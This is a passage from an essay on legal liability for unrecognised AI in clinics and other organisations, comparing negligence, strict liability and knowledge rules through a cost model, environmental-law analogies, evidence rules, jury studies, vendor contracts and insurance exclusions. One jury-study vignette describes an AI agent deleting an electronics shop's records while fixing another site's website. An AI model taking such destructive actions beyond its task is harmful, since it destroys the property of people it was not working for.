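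It is not settled whether German courts will treat Article 26 of the AI Act as a protective law. The duty to tell people about a high-risk system seems a good candidate, since it exists for their benefit. But a job applicant would struggle to prove that a notice would have got them the job. Failure to have anyone oversee the ranking would be a better basis for a claim, because a competent person might have noticed that older applicants were ranked at the bottom. The presumption of causation in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped here.

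### Small organisations and paperwork

The most common objection to such duties is their cost to small organisations. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed easing the AI Act's duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI. Its draft said the duty was an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and that one rule did not suit every deployer.

How hard such a law is to follow depends on what it requires. The bakery's owner could list its six programs on one page in an afternoon. Keeping the list accurate is harder, because any of the six vendors could change its product the following week. Specific notices from vendors would make that much easier, and Colorado's law already requires some notice of changes. A law could also exempt small firms from filing anything but still require them to check software that could seriously hurt someone.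 Even for a large organisation, looking for AI need not be expensive. The SBA mistakenly asked only one office, when it could have emailed the others too.

The more serious objection is that organisations will produce the documents and change nothing else. Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) told the inspector general that their fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI up to a minimum standard or stop using it. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. Removing the label may have been an honest correction, but it was also the easiest way to meet the deadline.

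Better checking would catch some of this. The Comptroller's staff found the 17 potential problems just by looking more carefully at companies that the city had already reviewed. A regulator could also compare an organisation's inventory with its purchasing records, and ask vendors which of their customers have AI features switched on. The vendors' answers would be especially useful because they would reveal systems that the organisation had unknowingly left out.

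## Which rule makes organisations look for unrecognised AI

An inventory law depends on officials checking what organisations report, and so far officials have caught rather little. Damages could work without officials, because an organisation that expects to pay for the harm its AI does has its own reason to find the AI. The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule, as a simple model with invented numbers shows.

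Suppose there is a 25% chance that a group of clinics uses software containing AI that nobody there has recognised. If the AI is there and stays unrecognised, it will do $200,000 of harm on average. If the group knows about it, staff can oversee it for $10,000, which cuts the expected harm to $40,000. Searching all the group's software costs $20,000.

Without a search, the expected harm is 25% of $200,000, or $50,000. A search costs the group $20,000. There is also a 25% chance that the group spends $10,000 on oversight and patients still suffer $40,000 of harm, which adds $12,500 on average. The expected total is $32,500, so the search is worth making.

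Under strict liability, the group pays for all the harm. It therefore faces the same two costs, $50,000 without a search and $32,500 with one, so it searches.

Under negligence, the group also expects to pay $50,000 if it doesn't search, because a careful group would have searched. If it searches and oversees what it finds, it has taken reasonable care and isn't liable for the remaining harm. The group therefore searches, because the search and occasional oversight cost it only $22,500 in total on average.

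Under a knowledge rule, an organisation that never looks for unrecognised AI owes nothing. It doesn't look, because it would then have to oversee any AI it found, which would cost $22,500.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a search always finds the AI, and that the group is solvent and uninsured and cares only about its average costs. Every injured patient traces the harm to the AI and sues, damages equal the harm, and lawsuits cost nothing. Under negligence, courts always hold a group that skipped the search liable for all the harm that followed, and never find a group careless if it searched and oversaw what it found. Under the knowledge rule, no court treats the group as wilfully blind.

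The model also assumes that the group cannot oversee AI it doesn't know about, which is often untrue. The clinic with the ranked inbox could have someone open every message by the end of the day without knowing that AI ranks them. If a safeguard like that cost $10,000 and cut the harm just as much, the group would do better to adopt it and skip the search, bringing its total cost to $20,000. The model therefore suits AI that staff can supervise only once they know it is there, such as a feature in prescribing software that suggests believable doses.

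At these prices, a search is worth making only if the chance of unrecognised AI is above about 13%. The chance may well be lower at a bakery with six programs, but the bakery can search in an afternoon.

### What economists found when everyone can trace the harm

The result for strict liability matches an older one in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads firms to learn as much about their risks as society would want, but whether negligence does so depends on the details of the rule. The 2014 paper also gives an example close to shadow AI, in which a company that gives its staff email and internet access has to decide whether to pay for advice on how they might abuse it.

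For unrecognised AI, the most important detail is whether the court considers if the group should have searched. If the court considers only whether the group acted carefully given what it knew, a group that knew nothing has done nothing wrong. It then pays nothing if it doesn't search and $22,500 if it does, the same as under a knowledge rule. A legislature that wants organisations to search therefore has to make searching part of reasonable care.

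A negligence rule can also lead to too much searching. In related work from 1992, Louis Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that a firm gains more than society does from information that lets it meet the standard of care, because meeting the standard also frees it from liability for the harm that still occurs. In the model, a search is worth making if it costs up to $37,500. But if courts held the group careless whenever it failed to oversee AI that was present, it would pay up to $47,500 for a search. Courts can prevent this by applying the Hand formula to the search itself and asking whether it would have been worth its cost.

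### When an inventory makes the harm easier to trace

The law professor Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell's result wrongly assumes injured people can get evidence about a risk from somewhere other than the company that created it. If they cannot, they will have no evidence about the risk when the company stays ignorant of it.

Suppose patients trace only half of the harm when the clinics have no inventory, and 90% when they do. The share rises because a patient's lawyer can demand a copy of the inventory and read that a model suggests doses.

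Under strict liability, the group now expects to pay $25,000 if it doesn't search. If it does, it expects to pay $31,500, made up of $20,000 for the search, an average of $2,500 for oversight and an average of $9,000 for the remaining harm, so it stops searching. Under negligence, it keeps searching because that still costs only $22,500. It isn't liable for the remaining harm, so being easier to sue doesn't add to its costs. If patients trace only 30% of the harm without an inventory, the group expects to pay $15,000 for doing nothing, so it stops searching under negligence too.

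The table gives the group's average cost without a search, then with one.

| Harm traced | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $50,000 or $32,500: searches | $50,000 or $22,500: searches | $0 or $22,500: does not search |
| 50% without an inventory, 90% with one | $25,000 or $31,500: does not search | $25,000 or $22,500: searches | $0 or $22,500: does not search |
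| 30% without an inventory, 90% with one | $15,000 or $31,500: does not search | $15,000 or $22,500: does not search | $0 or $22,500: does not search |

With these costs, negligence makes the group search if patients would trace more than 45% of the harm even if the group had no inventory. Strict liability does so only above 63%, so between 45% and 63% only negligence makes the group search.

The inventory is only part of the reason strict liability fails to make the group search in the middle row. If the law barred patients from using it, they would still trace half the harm, and searching would cost the group $27,500 under strict liability, compared with $25,000 for doing nothing. The group pays for the whole search but would have escaped liability for half the harm the search prevents.

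Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about companies that develop AI. He writes that strict liability makes it more costly for a company to learn that its product can cause harm, since the evidence helps injured people prove causation and the company then has to pay however careful it was. His example is a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and selling access through its own servers. Publishing is riskier, but it also makes it harder for the victim of a cyberattack to show which model the attacker used. Nothing offsets that advantage under strict liability, whereas under negligence, choosing the riskier method without a good reason could itself be careless.

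A clinic might face a similar choice between two messaging systems, one of which records how it ranked each message. Under strict liability, those records can only increase what the clinic pays. Under negligence, they could show that the clinic took care, and buying the system that keeps no records might be hard to defend.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence solves the problem. Under either rule, an internal document showing that a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. This probably matters less for deployers. A clinic that writes "may delay urgent messages" in its inventory and then adds a daily check is unlikely to have shown conscious disregard for its patients, though the document would be evidence against a clinic that wrote it and did nothing.

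Negligence cases might also help other deployers, because a patient's lawyer has to find out what the clinic failed to do. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls this way. A case that exposed a vendor's misleading release notes could prompt the vendor's other customers to check their own systems. Ramakrishnan doubts, however, that this benefit justifies making an injured person prove more.

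### Why higher damages may not help

One response to harm that people cannot trace is to raise damages in the cases they can. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), which is mainly about companies whose employees commit crimes or deliberate wrongs, explains why this can fail. A securities firm, for example, can record its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they also help the government prove any fraud that still happens, and under strict liability the firm pays for it.

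In one example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the government catches one in five, so the company can expect one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches half, so the company can expect one and a half fines and must also pay for the monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive, so the company won't monitor however large the fine is.

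In the clinics' case, strict liability has the same problem if patients would trace less than 18% of the harm without an inventory. If they would trace more, high enough damages would make the group search. If they would trace half the harm without an inventory, damages would have to be about 41% higher than the harm. But patients trace 90% of the harm once there is an inventory, so damages only 11% above the harm would make the group bear its full cost. At 41%, the group would pay for more harm than it causes and might give up software that does more good than harm. Arlen and Kraakman prove more generally that, under strict liability, the penalty that makes a company monitor properly is higher than the penalty that leads it to do the right amount of business.

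Their solution is a rule that sets a high penalty for companies that did not monitor and a lower one for companies that did. In the model, a group that did not search could pay double damages, and a group that searched could pay 11% more than the harm that patients trace. The group's average cost would then be $50,000 without a search and $32,500 with one, the same as when patients traced everything. So it would search, and it would still bear the full cost of its software. The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines have set corporate fines in roughly this way since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman think companies with good monitoring often pay too little under them.

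For AI, a court would need to know what share of the harm is traced, and nobody knows that. If the share were 30%, doubling the damages would give the group an expected bill of $30,000, which is not enough. European courts would also hesitate to award more than the injured person lost, because damages there generally aim only to compensate.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing, which makes it more likely that somebody catches a wrongdoer, from prevention, which makes the wrong harder to commit or less rewarding. They still think strict liability is usually better for prevention, because the company knows its own business and a court does not have to decide which precautions it should have taken. An AI inventory resembles policing because it leaves a record. Opening every message by the end of the day is prevention, so a clinic under strict liability gains from doing it even if it would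 rather not know why some messages arrive late.

They also think a duty to monitor makes a company's threats more believable. With shadow AI, staff may suspect that an employer who warns them it will check for unapproved tools would prefer not to find any. The warning is more convincing if the employer knows that failing to check could make it liable.

### What courts would have to get right

In the middle row of the table, a negligence rule makes searching worthwhile by only $2,500. That margin would disappear if courts excused more than one in ten of the groups that never searched, or if they blamed more than about 28% of the groups that had searched properly. Courts judging with hindsight could easily blame that many.

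Causation could remove the margin too. Even if a search led to oversight, $40,000 of the $200,000 of harm would remain. If courts made a careless group pay only for the harm a search would have prevented, its expected bill without a search would fall from $25,000 to $20,000, and it would not search. But as Ramakrishnan explains, courts tend to accept weaker evidence of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. A clinic that ignored a vendor's warning about its dosing software might therefore have to pay for an error that oversight would have missed.

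Arlen and Kraakman add that uncertainty about the legal standard can distort a company's behaviour even if courts are right on average. They think courts are better at checking whether a firm installed a device, such as a tape recorder, than at judging human effort. An AI inventory falls between the two, because a court can easily see that a clinic has one but not whether the person who compiled it asked any questions. Negligence therefore gives the group a reason to search only as thoroughly as a court can check, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to find more, at least when patients can trace the harm.

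Cheaper searches do more to make organisations look for unrecognised AI than any adjustment to the rules. If patients trace half the harm without an inventory, strict liability makes the group search when a search costs less than $13,500. If they trace 30%, negligence makes it search when the cost is below $12,500. A vendor that clearly announces its AI features could bring the cost well below either figure.

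Under a knowledge rule, lowering the price of a search would not be enough to make an organisation look for unrecognised AI, because even a free search could leave it paying for oversight. A notice that told the organisation about the AI would make searching unnecessary. Without one, if all harm were traced, the rule would prompt a search only if courts treated more than 45% of organisations that never searched as wilfully blind. The narrow American test for wilful blindness makes that very unlikely.

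People probably trace a much larger share of the harm from some types of AI than from others. A patient who receives the wrong dose knows who treated her, and her lawyer will ask how the dose was chosen. A job applicant whom a hiring platform ranks last usually doesn't know that the platform uses AI. Under the model, strict liability could make clinics look for dosing software, but perhaps no damages rule would do much for the applicant.

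### Chemical makers that did not test

The best evidence that companies respond to this incentive comes from the chemical industry. When Wagner wrote in 1997, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. She partly blames the law of causation. A person with cancer who sues has to produce research linking the disease to a product, and usually only the manufacturer is in a position to do that research. The manufacturer can generally avoid liability by doing none, and any tests it runs may give its opponents the evidence they need.

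Others could not easily do the missing tests. By 1987, the US government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years.

Wagner also reports figures from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council found enough research to at least partly assess the health risks of 94% of pesticides, 92% of drugs and 95% of food additives, which were all more closely regulated for safety. The figure was about 10% for unregulated chemicals. The products differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the testing rules probably explain much of it.

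Regulation does not always encourage organisations to look, however. Wagner notes that a manufacturer that reported a danger could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on its product, while one that knew nothing usually avoided attention. Only about 17% of the notices that companies filed on new chemicals contained any research on long-term safety. A law that punishes organisations for what their inventories reveal could likewise discourage them from looking for unrecognised AI.

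The comparison with AI is weaker in some respects. If a chemical company skips a test, nobody has the information, but if a clinic skips a search, the vendor still knows what it put in the software, and a patient's lawyer who suspects a model can ask. Wagner also limits her claim to harms that take years to appear and have many possible causes, whereas a delayed message does its damage within days. Hiring software resembles her cases more closely, because an applicant may be rejected for many reasons and rarely learns which.

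Chemical companies also employ scientists and lawyers who can weigh the risks of testing. The practice manager who doesn't open release notes has probably made no such calculation. No rule in the model will affect her until somebody, perhaps a lawyer or a trade association, tells her about it.

Wagner returned to the subject in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), which argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate widespread harms that they have chosen not to learn about. She builds on the law professor Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy" and would use tort law to produce information about what chemicals do.

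A court could do something similar for AI by presuming that an organisation's software caused the harm if the organisation had made no reasonable search. In the model, this would raise the share of harm that a group without an inventory pays for. If that share rose from 30% to above 45%, a negligence rule would once again make the group search. The presumption would not help people who never sue, though.

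### Buyers of polluted land

The United States has already tried rewarding people who investigate land before they buy it. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the current owner of polluted land liable for cleaning it up, even if somebody else polluted it decades earlier. In 1986 Congress added a defence for buyers who neither knew nor had reason to know about the pollution. To use it, a buyer must have made "all appropriate inquiry" into the land's past before the purchase.

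This phrase was vague at first. In 1993 ASTM, a private standards organisation, published a standard for Phase I environmental site assessments. A consultant studies old maps and government records, walks around the site and interviews people who know it, usually without taking soil samples. Lenders came to require these assessments, and they are now routine in American commercial property deals. In 2002 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its own standard. The resulting rule, which took effect in 2006, specifies who may carry out the inquiry and how recent it must be.

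Under the original defence, a buyer that inspected the land and found pollution lost its protection if it went ahead with the purchase, because it now knew about the pollution. This discouraged people from redeveloping old industrial sites. The 2002 law therefore also protects buyers who find pollution, if they inquired before buying and then take reasonable steps to deal with it. A legislature could likewise protect a clinic that discovers it is running a useful model and keeps using it under supervision.

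Inquiry alone is not enough to avoid liability. In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), a company investigated an old fertiliser site before buying it. A federal appeals court still held the company liable because the company had not cleaned out and filled the site's old sumps. A clinic that listed its dosing software in an inventory but did nothing more should be liable for the same reason.

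Superfund is good evidence that a legal defence can make inspections routine, and even create a profession to carry them out, once someone writes down what counts as a sufficient inspection. It is less clear how many of these inspections happen because of the defence. Cleanup bills can exceed the value of the land, so many buyers and lenders would want an inspection even without the defence.

Land seldom becomes polluted between the inspection and the sale, and the buyer can still refuse it. A software vendor can add a model the day after an inspection, when the clinic already has years of patients' messages in the system and would find it harder to leave. Land buyers also have public records to check and a bank that insists on an inspection before it lends. A clinic renewing a software subscription usually has neither. A similar defence for AI would probably need to require regular checks,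 and vendors would have to supply the records.

### Companies that audit themselves

Environmental law also offers evidence on whether legal protection for what companies find makes them look for problems. By the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits, which limited opponents' use of the reports against them. Some states also gave immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. The EPA adopted a more limited policy in 1995. It generally waives the part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through its own checks, reported it promptly and fixed it.

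In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the EPA's policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that protection encourages companies to come forward, but works better if they expect somebody to check. AI deployers currently have much less reason to expect checks.

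But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical violation companies reported under the policy was minor relative to those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Organisations might use protection for AI inventories in the same way, listing the spelling checker and the meeting transcriber but leaving out the software that decides whom to interview.

Toffel and Short found more positive results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and environmental performance. But these facilities volunteered, so they may already have been better managed than others.

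These studies mostly measure disclosure to a regulator, but the model concerns whether an organisation looks at all. A company that audited itself and kept quiet would not appear in the EPA's records. Environmental managers also know which pollutants they handle and which permits they need, whereas a clinic must first find out that there is anything to audit, and a privilege does not make that easier.

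Arlen and Kraakman thought that state audit privileges did not give companies enough incentive to monitor and report. In the model, too, the group was still better off not searching under strict liability, even when the inventory was kept out of court. But if a search cost $15,000 instead of $20,000, the same protection would be enough, because searching would cost $22,500 in total and doing nothing would cost $25,000.

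### Experiments

Experiments have mostly tested liability rules and people's willingness to stay ignorant separately. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014), participants acted as firms that could pay to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more safety than no liability did. But the difference was smaller than theory predicts, because many participants paid for safety even when they owed nothing for accidents.

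That is mildly encouraging for a knowledge rule, since some organisations would presumably look for their AI simply because they do not want to hurt anyone. But the participants knew about the risk from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have paid to discover it.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested whether people choose to find out if they might harm someone when they face no liability. Participants could take $6 or $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 and taking $5 would leave that person with $5, 74% took the $5. In another version, they did not know which choice would hurt the other person but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click, and most of those took the $6.

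Clicking the button was free, whereas an organisation has to pay for a search, so organisations may be more likely to stay ignorant. On the other hand, the sums were tiny, the harm was a few dollars to a stranger, and nobody had a professional duty to that person. Many clinic managers would surely look for unrecognised AI if they knew they could.

In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person who saw what the participant had done and could punish them by taking away money. This person punished participants less if they had chosen not to find out than if they had knowingly caused the same unfair result. If jurors feel the same way about a clinic that never asked its vendor, they may excuse more than one in ten, the limit for negligence in the model.

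## Whether the injured person is paid, and by whom

An organisation has little reason to look for AI if nobody can trace harm to it, and a patient who can't trace the harm is seldom paid. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, call this an information gap. People need a way to learn that AI harmed them before they can sue over it, and rules about evidence mostly help those who already suspect it.

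The clinic's patient knows when the message went out and when the reply came, and the medical record will probably show both dates without mentioning a model. The most telling evidence is in other people's messages. If the nurse opened forty later messages before this one, somebody has to explain why. But those messages are confidential, so the patient will probably have to sue before seeing that evidence.

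Under a negligence rule, the vendor's release notes may do much to show what a reasonable check would have found. A knowledge rule instead requires the patient to prove what someone at the clinic knew. Email records might show that the release notes arrived and nobody opened them, but under the simplest version of the rule, that evidence helps the clinic.

### Evidence in European courts

The European Union accepts in the recitals to its product liability Directive that injured people have had trouble gathering evidence, especially about complex products. Articles 9 and 10 are meant to address this, and they work best when the patient sues the vendor.

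Under Article 9, the patient must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The medical record, the dates and the vendor's announcement of the new feature would probably be enough. The court must then require the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", such as its tests of the model and its record of how the model scored the message. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the vendor's interest in protecting its trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of numbers. The vendor can also ask for relevant evidence from the patient if it shows a need for it.

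Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the patient, but the court must presume a defect in three situations: the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Ranking a message about crushing chest pain at the bottom of the list might be an obvious malfunction, but ranking a vaguer message slightly too low would not be. Once the patient has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. An injury from a late reply is the kind of harm one would expect from a model that ranks urgent messages too low.

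If these presumptions don't help, the court must still presume the defect or the causal link when the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that it is at least likely. According to the recitals, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by showing that the nurses were already two days behind.

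A vendor that never logged how its model ranked messages can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything, because it has no records to disclose. The Directive has no express equivalent of the expert group's presumption against producers that provide no logging. The patient might still use the fallback, since missing records make the case harder to prove.

Neither article does much to help a patient who sues the clinic, because both apply to claims over defective products and a claim against the clinic normally concerns its own carelessness. National procedure applies instead, and in most of Europe it gives claimants far less access to an opponent's files than American procedure does. The patient may get some help from the vendor, which has good reason to produce the notices it sent to the clinic.

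If the clinic put its own name on the app, it counts as a manufacturer and can face the presumptions. It has few means of rebutting them, because the model's records are on the vendor's servers. Unless its contract gives it access to those records, it may have to defend the model without being able to examine it.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. Its disclosure rules covered users of AI as well as providers (Kullas and Harta 2024, *AI Liability*), but only for high-risk systems, which may not include the clinic's inbox.

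### Evidence in American courts

American procedure gives patients more access to evidence than European procedure does, whoever the defendant is. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand relevant documents that are proportionate to the case, question the other's staff under oath and subpoena outsiders such as the vendor. The patient's lawyer can ask the practice manager what she had heard about the update and compare her answer with her emails. Patients therefore have a better chance under a knowledge rule in the United States than in Europe. But discovery is expensive, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages take few cases where the damages are modest.

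The vendor may have deleted its logs before the patient finds a lawyer. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A clinic that never knew about the logs can hardly have meant to do that. Many of these cases would be in state courts, some of which are harsher on careless losses.

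The two systems therefore have different gaps. The European presumption seems to apply only if the evidence exists, though it does not require bad intentions. The harshest American sanctions cover evidence that no longer exists, but only if someone got rid of it on purpose.

American courts also let juries infer a defect from the accident itself. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the accident must be of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes, and the evidence must not point solely to other causes. A jury could more easily infer a defect from a refrigerator that bursts into flames than from a late message, because messages are late for many reasons.

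The best precedent against the clinic may be *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. California's Supreme Court held that those in charge of him while he was unconscious could be called on to explain what happened. A patient whose message went astray somewhere between a clinic and its vendor is in a similar position. But courts have mostly limited *Ybarra* to patients under anaesthetic, and it applies only to injuries that seldom happen unless someone is careless.

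### How jurors share out the blame

If the patient sues both the clinic and the vendor, a jury in most states divides the fault among them by percentage. Some jurors may want to blame the AI, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online research platform, and trained them to recognise legal fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, and in every case somebody lost $100,000. In one, a scammer used a fan's cloned recording of an influencer's voice to fake her kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease was hospitalised after following a friend's AI-assisted weight-loss advice. In the third, a chatbot reproduced parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded. In the last, an AI agent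 deleted an electronics shop's records while fixing a restaurant's website on the same server.

Each case had a victim, a user who had put the AI to work, and the company that built and ran it. Nguyen and colleagues call the company the "deployer", but it corresponds to the clinic's vendor, and the clinic is most like the user.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) initially gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the cases about the novel and the deleted records, where the company had helped to cause the harm.

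In 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI (73%), the company did not absorb all of the AI's share when the AI was removed. The user alone gained fault in 31 of these, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for a proportional rise, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame moving to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

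This should worry a clinic, because a juror who blames the software may go on to blame the organisation that used it. If the damages are $500,000, ten extra percentage points of fault cost the clinic $50,000. It should worry patients too, because jurors might decide that the patient should have phoned, which reduces the award in most states and defeats the claim entirely in a few.

The study's users all knew they were using AI, so it cannot show how jurors would treat a clinic that did not know. Jurors might sympathise with the clinic or think it should have known. The participants also decided alone after reading a paragraph, without hearing from lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

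In the last part of the study, some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in a defendant's share of fault, across a threshold, makes a large difference in money. One such rule, joint and several liability, lets the victim collect the whole award from a defendant with only 1% of the fault. Participants rarely moved their verdicts across these thresholds, doing so in 10 of 258 verdicts under such a rule and 3 of 131 without one.

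Nguyen and colleagues think legislatures could apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, without tempting jurors to invent fault. This would better protect victims when the user has no money. But a clinic with 5% of the fault could end up also paying the share of a vendor with 95%.

### What the contract lets the clinic recover

A clinic that has paid a patient will want to recover the money from its vendor, but software contracts usually cap what the vendor owes. Lawyers often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) attributes the figure to a recent study and adds that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees.

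The figure matches one in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In that data, 81% of subscription software contracts in general also had caps, so AI vendors are not very unusual. Mack does not report the sample size or how high the caps were, so the detail about monthly fees must come from somewhere else. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* puts the usual cap for subscription software at twelve months' fees, which is a safer assumption for the clinic.

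Mack found larger differences in other terms. Only 17% of the AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of subscription software contracts. Only 38% of the AI vendors capped what the customer could owe. Many AI contracts therefore cap what the vendor could owe the clinic but not what the clinic could owe the vendor.

A cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Article 15 of the European Union's Directive also forbids businesses from limiting their liability to injured people. The cap limits what the clinic can recover from the vendor after paying the patient. If the cap is one year's subscription fees of $12,000 and the clinic has paid a patient $500,000, it can recover $12,000 at most. It may recover nothing, because these contracts commonly exclude "consequential" losses as well, and the vendor will argue that damages paid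 to a patient are consequential.

The clinic that questioned its vendor could argue that the cap does not apply if the vendor knew its answer was false. American courts generally do not let a company cap its liability for its own fraud, and some apply the same rule to gross negligence. An honest mistake by support staff would probably not be enough to avoid the cap.

European clinics may have another way to recover money from the vendor. The Directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's claim, by law or by contract, bring it, so a clinic or insurer that had paid the patient could sue the vendor much as the patient could have. The vendor would argue that its cap still applies because Article 15 protects only the injured person, and the Directive does not clearly settle whether that is right.

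A deployer that sells a product containing another company's software may be unable to recover the compensation it pays. A company that makes blood-pressure monitors can normally seek reimbursement from the software house that wrote a faulty module, but not if the software house was a small enterprise when it put the module on the market and the monitor company had agreed to waive its claim.

#### Indemnities

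An indemnity is a contract term in which one party promises to cover another's liability. Business Law Today (2024) recommends that businesses get one from their AI vendors, because a customer usually controls only how it uses the system and what data it enters. But Loring and Sevener report that vendors routinely require customers to indemnify them instead, including for discriminatory results.

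Suppose the patient sues only the vendor and wins $500,000. If the clinic has promised to cover claims arising from its use of the software, the vendor may seek reimbursement from the clinic. A knowledge rule would not protect the clinic, because it limits only the clinic's liability to the patient. The clinic has some defences. American courts tend to read these clauses narrowly, and many will not make a customer pay for the vendor's own carelessness unless the clause clearly says so. Colorado voids some of these clauses in discrimination cases.

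#### When the contract never mentions AI

Many customers signed before their vendor added any AI, so their contracts do not mention it. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends agreeing on who is responsible for compliance and penalties, since ambiguity helps neither side. Without such terms, the clinic has to rely on the contract's general terms.

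The deployer's best claim against the vendor is probably that the software no longer matches its documentation. If the manual promised messages in order of arrival and the update reordered them, the vendor broke its promise, whether or not the update used AI. An old contract for ordinary software is more likely to contain that promise than a new contract for AI. But the vendor may point to a clause that lets it change features, or it may have rewritten the manual on the day of the update. The contract's general liability cap applies to AI mistakes as it does to any other fault.

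The clinic may also have rights outside the contract. A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim a contribution from others who are liable to the same person. If it was liable without fault, for example through a nondelegable duty, it can sometimes recover the full amount. A broadly worded cap may limit these claims too.

Shadow AI leaves an employer with even less recourse. The nurse who pasted messages into a chatbot accepted its terms herself, and consumer terms commonly cap the provider's liability at what the user has paid or a small sum such as $100.

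### Insurers that exclude AI

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered harm from AI because nothing in the policies excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries to the public. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

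By April, the large insurers Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. He also cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Despite the article's title, the number of filing records does not show how many customers have the exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms but did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). No leading court decision had interpreted the forms by then.

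Customers can buy back some of the excluded cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions specialist AI insurance from Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's. But Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reports that no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces what the exclusions remove. An organisation that does not know it runs AI also has no reason to look for AI insurance.

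#### Whether the exclusion reaches the clinic's model

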